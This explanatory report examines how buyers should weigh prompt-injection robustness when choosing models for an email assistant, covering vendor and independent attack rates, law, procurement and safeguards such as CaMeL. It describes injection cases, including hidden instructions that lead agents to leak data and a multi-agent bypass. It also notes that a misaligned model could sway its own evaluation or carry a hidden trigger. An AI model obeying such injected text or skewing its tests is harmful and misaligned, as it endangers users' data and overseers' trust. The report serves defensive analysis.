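An outside test can rank models differently from the developer's own. In OpenAI's August figures, Luna was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, with an average attack success rate of 2.94% against 3.32% for Terra. But the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained hijacked Luna almost four times as often as Terra on single attempts. A buyer who relied on OpenAI's averages would have picked Luna, the cheapest model, believing it was also the most robust. The reversed ranking is more troubling than the much higher rates Yin and colleagues found, which are unsurprising because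 the two tests used different scenarios and they worked hard to make their attacker strong.

Developers also use their own models in testing. For the browsing test in the Opus 4.5 card, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each attack had succeeded. Anthropic considered the judge strict because it rarely missed a success and sometimes reported false ones. By the time of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had a program check the outcome instead, which is easier for an outsider to trust. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, but didn't think this had been a significant risk.

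PromptArmor and NeuralTrust, which are independent of the labs, also have an interest in what they report, because they sell security products and benefit when buyers worry. Their independence is still valuable, because PromptArmor can publish a dismal result for Grok 4.5 without asking xAI. The labs' testers and the security vendors have opposite biases, so a finding that both report deserves more confidence than a finding from only one of them. Both report a broad decline in attack success against the leading models since 2025.

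### What governments, assessors and certifiers test

Government institutes seem the obvious neutral checkers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the clearest public example of one testing for injection. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team found two ordinary software vulnerabilities that at first looked useless because of other protections in the product, then combined them with an agent hijacking attack. The combination worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

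This was a better test of the product than any benchmark score, because the danger came from a deceived model combined with flawed software, which a test of the model alone or a conventional security review would have missed. But it doesn't give a buyer a current measure of the product's security, since the 50% figure described an attack that stopped working the next day, and CAISI did not certify how secure the product was afterward. The arrangement was also voluntary, and the account of it comes from the company that was tested.

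The UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI in the same period concerned misuse by the user, not injection. Its experts looked for ways around the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. They had unusually deep access, including to prototypes and the reasoning of OpenAI's internal monitoring models, and submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The institute has contributed to injection testing by sponsoring the 2026 competition and by working with Gray Swan to develop the benchmark that Anthropic used.

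The label "tested by the UK AI Security Institute" doesn't specify what the institute tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on the institute's evaluations of alignment (whether the model pursues goals its developer didn't intend) and of how easily others can monitor the model's reasoning. It also includes a section on an alignment evaluation by Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator. It has no equivalent section on outside evaluation of prompt injection.

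The same goes for private assessors who get access before a launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes about three weeks of work on an OpenAI model, all of it on biological risk. SecureBio could test the model with the outer classifiers switched off, as well as a variant without biological safeguards. Injection tests with comparable access would be very informative for deployers, who often run models without the vendor's filters.

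Certification comes closer to what a purchasing department wants. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insuring AI agents, publishes a standard for them called AIUC-1. To be certified, a company must have outsiders test its agent against hostile inputs, including prompt injection, and must repeat technical tests through the year. The standard also calls for limits on what the agent can access. SOC 2 reports, which many software buyers request, examine a company's general security controls and don't require anyone to attempt prompt injection.

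Testing the agent as a customer would use it avoids applying a rate measured on a bare model to a different product. An organisation with money in insurance also has a reason to want accurate results, although it earns fees from certificates too. A certificate for a mail assistant shows only that the vendor's tested configuration passed. It doesn't cover another company's assistant built on the same model, or the vendor's own assistant after a customer adds connectors or loosens the approval settings. The test report behind the certificate is more useful because it gives the attacks, attempts and failures.

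### When a test wears out or a model changes

Developers replace a test once their models score too well on it. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning had saturated the computer-use test and that it would develop stronger attacks. In February 2026, the attack success rate for computer use against Opus 4.6, with reasoning on and without safeguards, was 78.6% after 200 attempts. Stronger attacks probably explain much of the apparent sharp drop in robustness between the two models, but nobody can work out how much from these two results.

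By the time of Opus 4.8, three more tests had become too easy. Gray Swan's automated attacker could no longer find successful attacks in the coding environments, so Gray Swan trained a stronger one against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Anthropic tells readers not to compare the new results with those in previous cards. Opus 4.8 had also reached near-zero attack success rates on the old browsing test, so Anthropic hired professional attackers to find new attacks in 129 more complex environments. Anthropic describes Gray Swan's older benchmark as largely saturated and noisy, with scenarios designed for weaker models.

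Vendors are right to replace a test once attacks almost never succeed on it, since otherwise they would keep advertising success rates of zero. But results on the new test can't be compared directly with earlier ones, and the vendor chooses when to switch. It could announce "near-zero" success just before retiring a test, then introduce the new one with a model that happens to do well on it. Anthropic reports an improvement for Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6 that it "assessed, in part, using a new benchmark", and a reader can accept that only because the older model was also tested on the new benchmark.

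The standard remedy is to run old models on the new test. In the Opus 4.8 card, this shows that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on the new coding attacks, which succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against Opus 4.7 with reasoning on. Opus 4.7 did worse on the browsing attacks, at 40.0% against 31.5%. But the professionals had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on the other models, so the comparison may overstate Opus 4.8's advantage.

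The mix of attacks behind a robustness figure can change while the figure's name stays the same. Anthropic used to report both direct and indirect attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark but has since dropped the direct ones, because a malicious user is a different threat from a hijacker. VentureBeat considers the reasoning sound but notes that the change makes comparisons between years harder. The title of the chart under the Opus 4.5 slogan refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", which could mean both kinds or only indirect ones. Its figure of 63.0% after 100 attempts may therefore not be comparable with the 9.6% that Anthropic later reported for Opus 4.8 on indirect attacks.

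Models and products also change after testing. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported on 30 October that an early variant, with the outer classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of biological orders. OpenAI sent updated configurations on 6 November, and an updated variant refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The test worked as intended, since OpenAI fixed the fault before release. But a report dated 30 October would have described a model that nobody can buy. Buyers also need to check whether injection results come from the snapshot on sale.

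New safeguards can change the rate substantially even when the model stays the same. When Anthropic improved the safeguards in its browser extension, the rate for Opus 4.5 fell from 7.6% to 1.4%, though customers would have seen the same model name in the menu throughout.

### What the law requires of a claim

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, including advertising aimed at businesses. An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and if the claim refers to tests, the advertiser needs at least the evidence it describes. Vague praise (puffery) is exempt. "Our most secure model yet" is at the vaguer end, though a company might still have to show that its earlier models did worse. "Harder to trick than any other frontier model" can be tested. Anthropic had a test and printed the results beneath the sentence,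 so it is in a good position to defend the claim. The word "any" would be harder to defend if Anthropic's only evidence at the time covered the two rivals in the chart.

Caveats in a system card give a company only limited protection against a charge of misleading advertising. The FTC holds that a qualification must be clear and close to the claim, and that small print can't correct a misleading headline. Anthropic's caveats don't contradict its slogan, since a model can be the hardest to trick and still be easy to trick. An advertisement that called an agent "immune to prompt injection", with a 2% attack success rate reported on page 80 of a PDF, would be much harder to defend.

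No regulator appears to have brought a case over a claim about prompt injection. The nearest precedent is a December 2024 case in which the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video. The company settled, and the order requires it to support such claims with competent and reliable testing. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the tool on academic writing and that independent tests on general text had found it 53% accurate. A vendor could face a similar complaint if it advertises a 97% robustness score from its own test environments to customers whose agents work in quite different ones.

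European rules are stricter about comparisons. Under the EU directive on misleading and comparative advertising, which protects businesses, an advertiser that identifies a competitor must compare features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. The verifiability requirement is hard to meet when a benchmark's attacks are secret, but publishing them would help attackers and let competitors train on them. One solution would be for an independent body to hold the attacks and rerun the test on request.

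Securities law applies when investors rely on the claim. A company that sells shares may not misstate a material fact or mislead investors by leaving one out. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. The SEC also brought a case over security claims against SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had compromised. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of that case and treated general assurances in blog posts and press releases as puffery, but let the SEC proceed over specific statements about security practices on the company's website. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether those statements were fraudulent. By the judge's distinction, a precise attack success rate carries more legal risk than a slogan, which gives companies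 a reason to publish fewer numbers.

If a prompt injection caused an assistant to leak a customer's files, the customer would have to prove that the vendor's robustness claim was misleading when the vendor made it, which would be difficult. One successful attack is consistent with any attack success rate above zero, so the customer would need test results for the same model version and settings. By then, the vendor may have withdrawn both the model and the test.

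## How does model choice enter buying decisions and contracts?

A customer has more influence before signing a contract than after a leak. It can ask for test results, write them into the agreement, or buy from someone else. The options that will work depend on whether it is buying a model or a finished product.

A company that builds its own mail assistant buys access to a model, picks the version, names it in its software and can read its system card. A company that buys a finished assistant leaves the choice to the supplier, who may use several models and replace one with a cheaper one without telling anyone. Even the supplier may not know exactly what it is running. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, points out that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

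The buyer of a finished assistant can't use any published attack success rate until the supplier names the model. But the supplier can promise more than a model developer can, because it controls the assistant's tools and permissions and so can pay testers to attack the whole product as customers use it.

### Questionnaires and approved lists

Large organisations usually send suppliers a security questionnaire before they buy software. The best-known one for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), released in June and adapted from the Alliance's widely used cloud questionnaire. Suppliers can answer it themselves, or an outside assessor can use it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), it has 320 questions and accompanies version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix, whose model security domain has 13 controls and lists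 prompt injection among the threats.

Questions of this type establish only whether a supplier has a control. A supplier could truthfully answer that it defends against prompt injection whether attacks on its model succeed 0.5% or 8.5% of the time. GLACIS (2026), a company, gives away a template as marketing that has more than 80 questions, one of them on prompt injection defences. The template also includes a scoring rubric and requires evidence, which helps if the buyer reads it.

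The most useful extra question to ask the supplier of a mail assistant is which models read text from outside the company, including small models that only screen or summarise it. A supplier asked about "the model" might not think to mention these. In PromptArmor's test of a sales workflow, the check that let the attack through ran on the default small model.

Many companies also keep a list of models that staff may use. Listing only a model's name is not enough, because a setting such as extended reasoning can change its robustness, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5. Each entry should also give the version, the reasoning setting, the permitted task and the date of the last test. The permission should be specific enough for an administrator to apply, such as "Approved for reading outside mail, with a person approving each reply". The list also has to cover models inside purchased products, or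 staff will use unapproved models without knowing it.

### What developers promise in their terms

The large developers' standard terms promise little about how a model behaves under attack. Neither OpenAI's 2025 business terms nor Anthropic's commercial terms promised any level of resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI promised that its service would materially match its documentation and committed to a security programme protecting customer data from unlawful access and loss, but otherwise supplied the service "as is". Anthropic also supplied its services "as is" and did not promise error-free output. Both companies capped most damages at roughly a year's fees.

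If an assistant forwarded a customer's files to a stranger, the customer would find it hard to rely on these promises. The customer's own mail tool would have sent the files when the model called it, so nobody would have broken into OpenAI's servers. The service would also have matched its documentation, where OpenAI tells developers that its filters can't catch every attack. That warning helps careful deployers, but it also protects OpenAI in a dispute.

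Developers can reasonably refuse to warrant that attacks will succeed less than, say, 1% of the time, because they control neither the attackers nor the customer's tools. But they could warrant that a named version passed an agreed test, and the contract could let the customer leave without penalty if a later version fails it. A small customer is unlikely to get this term from OpenAI or Anthropic, but might get it from a mail assistant company that needs the sale.

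### Public purchasing rules

Governments have more bargaining power, and some have used it to demand information and testing rights. None of the public rules below requires a supplier to provide an attack success rate for prompt injection.

| Rule or guidance | What it adds to a purchase | Injection results |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | Contract terms on testing, monitoring and notice of new AI features | Not required |
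| OMB, memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | Agencies obtain model or system cards for language models | Only if the card contains them |
| US General Services Administration (GSA), AI clause (October 2026) | Notice of weakened guardrails; government may test and suspend the model | Not required, but the government may run its own tests |
| FedRAMP, the US approval scheme for cloud services | Assessment against controls from SP 800-53 | No hijacking rate set |
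| UK government's AI Playbook (2025) | Advice on buying and securing AI, with prompt injection as a known threat | Not required |
| EU model contract clauses for buying AI (2025) | Duties on robustness and cybersecurity, with details for the parties to fill in | Only if the buyer adds them |

OMB wrote the December 2025 memorandum to make agencies' language models truthful and politically neutral. The system cards it calls for may also help agencies with prompt injection, because Anthropic publishes its attack success rates in them. An agency relying on Gemini 3's card, however, would have found only a claim of improvement over earlier models.

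The GSA, which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, went furthest. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the clause covers chatbots, agents and office tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It therefore applies to both kinds of purchase. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including ones that users accept with a click. If compliance depends on how an agency configures the model, the contractor must supply guidance and the technical means to configure it.

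*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a GSA clause requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance. The government may run automated assessments for safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which remains policy until the GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

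A drop in resistance to injection would probably count as weaker behavioural constraints, but the contractor has to notice the drop before reporting it. A supplier who moves a mail assistant to a cheaper model without testing it against injection attacks may sincerely believe that nothing has weakened. The government has the right to test the model itself, but that can reveal the drop only if an agency uses the right.

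Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, considers the clause a good template for private buyers because it combines notice of a model change with early access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. With notice alone, a customer learns only when the model will change. With early access, the company could run the same hostile emails against the old and new models while both are available, then decide whether to switch, add an approval step or leave. Zava warns private buyers not to assume they have the GSA's bargaining power.

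Industry objected mainly to the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, describes complaints about both from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. The GSA mostly dropped the phrase. It also relaxed the rules on foreign control for models whose developers publish everything, including code and training data, but not for open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights.

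### Measured hijacking rates and Chinese models

The GSA's foreign-control rules concern a model's provenance, meaning who made it and under which government. In the American debate over Chinese models, people often cite provenance and robustness in the same argument, partly because a government test found a large difference in robustness.

In September 2025, NIST's testing centre CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Buyers of mail assistants should worry about these results, because hijacked agents in the simulations sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login credentials.

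NIST's announcement gives the ratio without the rates behind it. A twelvefold difference could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%, which would call for very different precautions. The ratio also applies to particular models from 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless generalized to all foreign AI, saying the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation gave buyers a good reason to avoid those DeepSeek models for agents, but it tested no models from other Chinese developers or from France or Canada.

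In June 2026, the think tank CNAS (2026) repeated the 12-fold ratio in its policy advice, in the present tense and as a fact about DeepSeek-based agents in general. By then the figure was nine months old and described models that DeepSeek had since replaced. CNAS recommended, among other things, that the Department of Commerce publish national security assessments of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of their release, which would help with the problem of outdated figures.

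CAISI's later evaluations emphasized other properties. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most capable from any Chinese developer when it was released in November 2025. In 2026, NIST published results on how well Kimi K3 builds working exploits from known vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute took part in that evaluation, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A model's skill at attacking matters to anyone defending a network, but it doesn't show whether the model would obey instructions in a stranger's email.

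PromptArmor's FrontierBreach is a newer comparison of how well models resist hijacking. On its November 2026 leaderboard, attack success rates ranged from 30.5% to 51.4% for the eight Chinese models and from 2.4% to 91.4% for the 14 American ones. The unweighted averages are about 41% for the Chinese models and 29% for the American ones. The seven most robust models and the two least robust are all American. A rule against Chinese models would therefore permit Grok 4.5, which had the worst result. A rule against models with a rate above 25% would exclude every Chinese model and half of the American ones.

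No single figure replaces the 12-fold ratio either, because the choice of American model can make the multiple frightening or reassuring. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's hijacking rate was 51.4%, about 21 times that of Gemini 4 Carbon, seven times that of GPT-6 Astra, one and a half times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and little more than half that of Grok 4.5.

### The House committees' case

In April 2026, two House committees, chaired by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began asking American companies why they used Chinese models. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that they wanted to know about "the decisions behind their model choice". Airbnb had adopted Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because, in its chief executive's words, it was "fast and cheap". In its letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed censorship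 and manipulation of information under Chinese law first among the risks. Yet a customer service agent reads messages from strangers, so the committee could reasonably have asked for Airbnb's prompt injection test results.

*House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes a July letter in which the committees acknowledged that companies choose Chinese open-weight models for their competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

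The joint report that followed on 20 November combines several arguments, most of which a hijacking test couldn't answer.

| Argument | What it concerns | Would a low hijacking rate answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models censor and manipulate information under Chinese law | Content and origin | No |
| Developers used fraudulent accounts to copy American models' abilities | The developer's conduct | No |
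| Cheap models create a dependence that is costly to undo | Supply | No |
| Users can strip the safeguards from downloadable weights | Misuse | No |
| Security properties may differ in ways ordinary evaluations miss | Robustness, and trust in the developer | Only in part |

The last argument is the strongest reason to consider provenance in a security decision. A developer could train a model to behave well in tests and badly in response to a rare signal, and a benchmark with a few hundred scenarios would be unlikely to detect this. A buyer with reason to distrust the developer should therefore be less reassured by a low attack success rate. But this argument concerns deliberate sabotage. The differences on FrontierBreach concern ordinary weakness, which can let strangers easily hijack a model even when its developer is trustworthy.

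In August, CNAS (2026) similarly combined different kinds of evidence, listing weak safeguards against users' requests for help with hacking and scams alongside chip smuggling, copying of American models and military use. Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that run open models, argued the opposite in its comments to the GSA: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship".

According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and evaluating them systematically. The proposed ban depends on a model's country of origin and sets no threshold for hijacking rates. Measured rates have therefore influenced the argument for restrictions more than their terms. For someone worried about injection, the most useful recommendation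 may be an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. It would let the buyer of a mail assistant look up test results for each model in it, Chinese or American.

Congress had already taken up a milder bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Lawmakers may not be able to do more than publicise risks outside government purchasing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says procurement bans are possible but nobody can really ban weights that are freely available online, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot.

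### What the tiers cost

Price drives many of these choices, and the gap between tiers is now very wide. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that Anthropic's cheap model costs $0.10 and $0.50 for requests of up to 100,000 tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

Suppose the mail assistant handles 10,000 emails a day, each requiring 10,000 input tokens (the message, earlier correspondence, standing instructions and tool descriptions) and 500 output tokens.

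| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One email | 10 cents | 0.125 cents |
| One day | $1,000 | $12.50 |
| One year | $365,000 | about $4,560 |

Fable costs 80 times as much as Haiku for any mix of input and output, if both models use the same number of tokens. Haiku may use more, because its reasoning can't be switched off. Haiku's price also rises fivefold for correspondence above 100,000 tokens, so Fable then costs only 16 times as much.

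Reusing stored text narrows the gap further. Fable's price for cached input, which it has already processed, is $0.20 per million tokens. If 8,000 of the 10,000 input tokens are the same each time, an email costs just under 4 cents instead of 10, before any storage charge.

Token prices can also mislead when a weak model needs more tokens or attempts to finish a task. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

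Whether the expensive tier is worth its price as a defence depends on what the company pays for each hijacking it avoids. That cost is *c*/(*h* × *d*), where *h* is the share of emails that are hostile, *d* is how much the better model lowers the attack success rate, and *c* is the extra cost per email, here about 9.9 cents. If one email in 10,000 is hostile and the better model cuts the rate from 10% to 1%, avoiding one hijacking costs about $11,000. If it cuts the rate by only one percentage point, the cost is almost $99,000. These rates are invented, but a company could work out *d* from its own test results. Without them, it can't tell how much protection it is paying for.

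The calculation treats the whole extra cost as security spending. A company that wants Fable for better summaries anyway gets any added robustness at no further cost. Other companies could send only outside mail to Fable, which would cut the daily bill to $210 if outside mail is a fifth of the total. This creates a new weakness, though, because a message forwarded by a colleague can contain a stranger's text and would go to the cheaper model.

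If a contract caps liability at one year's fees, choosing a cheaper model also lowers the most a customer can recover in a dispute. A customer running this assistant on Haiku could recover at most about $4,560 from the developer, even if it proved its case.

### When a different model answers

A company can choose a model carefully and still have a different one process some of its email. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began automatically routing each request to a faster model or a slower reasoning model, and it switched users to smaller versions once they reached their usage limits. This is a sensible way to save computing power, but the model that processes a hostile email late in a busy day may differ from the one that processed a test email that morning.

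Claude Fable 5.2, like Fable 5.1, switches some requests to another model for safety reasons. In most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 handles requests flagged by its cybersecurity safeguards, and Opus 5 handles those flagged by its biology safeguards. Anthropic leaves API customers to set up this fallback themselves. An ordinary office would seldom trigger it, but an IT department receives many emails about vulnerabilities, which could. Since the switch depends on content, the sender of an email has some influence over which model reads it.

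A deployer should test its fallback model on the same tasks as its first choice. The fallback to Opus 4.8 did no harm in the external test of Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 did badly in Anthropic's browsing tests without safeguards. Zava recommends keeping a standby model from another company in case a vendor fails. This is good advice for continuity, but the deployer should test the standby too, because it will read the same hostile emails once it takes over.

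Developers also retire old versions. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft let cloud customers choose whether to upgrade their OpenAI models automatically and, if so, whether to do it when a new default version appeared or when the old one expired. Automatic upgrades save work and usually bring a better model, but the new model can be more vulnerable to attack. On FrontierBreach, attacks succeeded far more often against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against the older Kimi K3.

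A company that runs downloaded weights can keep using the version it tested even after the developer retires it, because nobody can withdraw the company's copy. However, the company then misses any improvements the developer has since made in resisting attacks. The licence for the next version may also be more restrictive. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

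Deployers who call a model through an API can detect most switches to a different model. The response normally includes the name of the model that produced it, so their software can log the name, compare it with the approved version and hold outgoing mail if the two differ. Customers of a finished assistant can do this only if the supplier passes the name on, a small request that they could put in the contract.

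## Does a stronger model displace safeguards built around it?

An architectural safeguard is a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model writes, such as holding outgoing mail when an unapproved model answers. Such limits take effort to build and usually make an agent less useful. A company that has paid for a very robust model may wonder whether it still needs them, or may neglect them without deciding to. The loss would depend on what the limits do that a model can't.

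### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

The simplest limit is to remove a permission. *Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) tested a rule much like the one that keeps the mail assistant's messages inside the company. Six small open models, with one to four billion parameters each, did office tasks using quarterly reports that contained hidden instructions. A separate tool server refused any email to an outside address.

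IBM's Granite 4.0 followed the hidden instruction in 6 of 12 attempts and Qwen3.5-2B in none, but no email left the company in any of those six. The server's limit on outside email also stopped leaks that resistance to injection would not have prevented. Qwen tried 18 times to send messages outside the company because its users had asked it to, once to send a customer's record to a Gmail address, and the server refused every time.

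Twelve attempts per model are too few to rank the models. The limit did not stop Granite from sending colleagues 17 emails that nobody had asked for, and a hijacked assistant could spread phishing links the same way. The server also blocked a report meant for the board at a holding company's domain, which many real companies would want delivered.

More detailed permission rules can block more attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent, a system that enforces privileges outside the model, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. On another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

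Permissions can't prevent abuse of the access an agent needs for its job. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that a sandboxed agent with passwords and internet access can still leak the passwords. He suggests keeping them in a separate process. The agent picks a tool and fills in a few fields, and the other process makes the network call. The agent can't leak the passwords because it never has them, but programmers have to define every such tool in advance, and the agent can't improvise.

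### Asking a person first

The company could instead require an employee to approve each message. An employee can in principle judge any recipient and any content, but people who see many requests stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed six of the 143 that people caught, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

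The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its product. An employee may also spot a confidential file going to an unknown address more easily than a programmer can judge a line of code, but an approval button doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the action.

Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). Rules the participants wrote beforehand blocked less unwanted behaviour than either individual approvals or automatic review. Participants had explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions that went ahead.

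### Keeping strangers' text away from the tools

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: reading untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Email-Bot has all three. A company could remove one by limiting it to mail from trusted senders, cutting it off from private files and old mail, or letting it write drafts but not send them. If an agent needs all three, Meta's fallback is human supervision, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

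A deployer can apply this rule without knowing any attack success rate. However, Meta designed it to prevent only the worst outcomes. For example, an assistant with no access to private data can still send phishing links to colleagues. The rule also applies to one session at a time, while an agent's memory can last longer. McKerchar warns that a poisoned memory entry loads in every later session, including ones with different permissions.

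Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes Meta as saying the rule applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Under that condition, a sufficiently robust model could displace the rule.

Another approach splits the assistant into two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls proposing this "Dual LLM" design in 2023. The first model takes the user's instructions and has the tools, but never sees untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text and stores a summary under a label. The first model can then have the software display the summary without seeing the summary itself. The reader agent that OpenClaw suggests gives weaker protection, because the main agent reads the summary. OpenClaw also warns that handling each Gmail message in a separate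 session doesn't remove the agent's tools or permissions.

Even the stricter version has a flaw. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reader has to find the address, and a malicious instruction in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The model with tools then follows its plan exactly, but the document goes to the wrong person.

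Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the design mentioned earlier for its guarantees, addresses this in four steps:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls a tool-less reader whenever a step requires understanding untrusted text.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may read it, and passes the tags on to anything computed from that value.
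4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security rules, such as "send email only to trusted recipients".

For "summarise my inbox", the program has no step that sends mail, and nothing in the inbox can add one. For Bob's document, the program has a sending step, but the address comes from the notes, so the interpreter checks it against the list of trusted recipients. If the address isn't on the list, the interpreter can ask the user.

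Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and each doubtful case adds another request for a tired person to approve. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection*, a blog post, adds that CaMeL may not reject phishing text that the assistant shows its user. CaMeL also can't plan for "do what this email asks", because the instructions are in the untrusted text, and people probably want a mail assistant to handle such requests quite often.

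### CaMeL's costs, and a gap between agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an October preprint (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), shows that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In its demonstration, a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send Julie a summary on Slack. The database contains a hidden instruction to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents handle the instruction only as data. But the coordinator includes the summary, with the instruction in it, in its message to the notification agent, which treats the whole message as its user's request and adds the email to its plan.

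Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under mild assumptions, untrusted data can influence the plan of any system with more than one agent and a source of such data, even if every agent is secure on its own. If an agent that reads the data can give instructions to another agent, some user request will lead it to write an instruction based on what it read. If the agent that reads the data only takes instructions, the agent above it can base its next question on the answer to the last one.

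The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The test used 949 attacked tasks and 97 ordinary ones per model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, with Multi-CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, with Multi-CaMeL |
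|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

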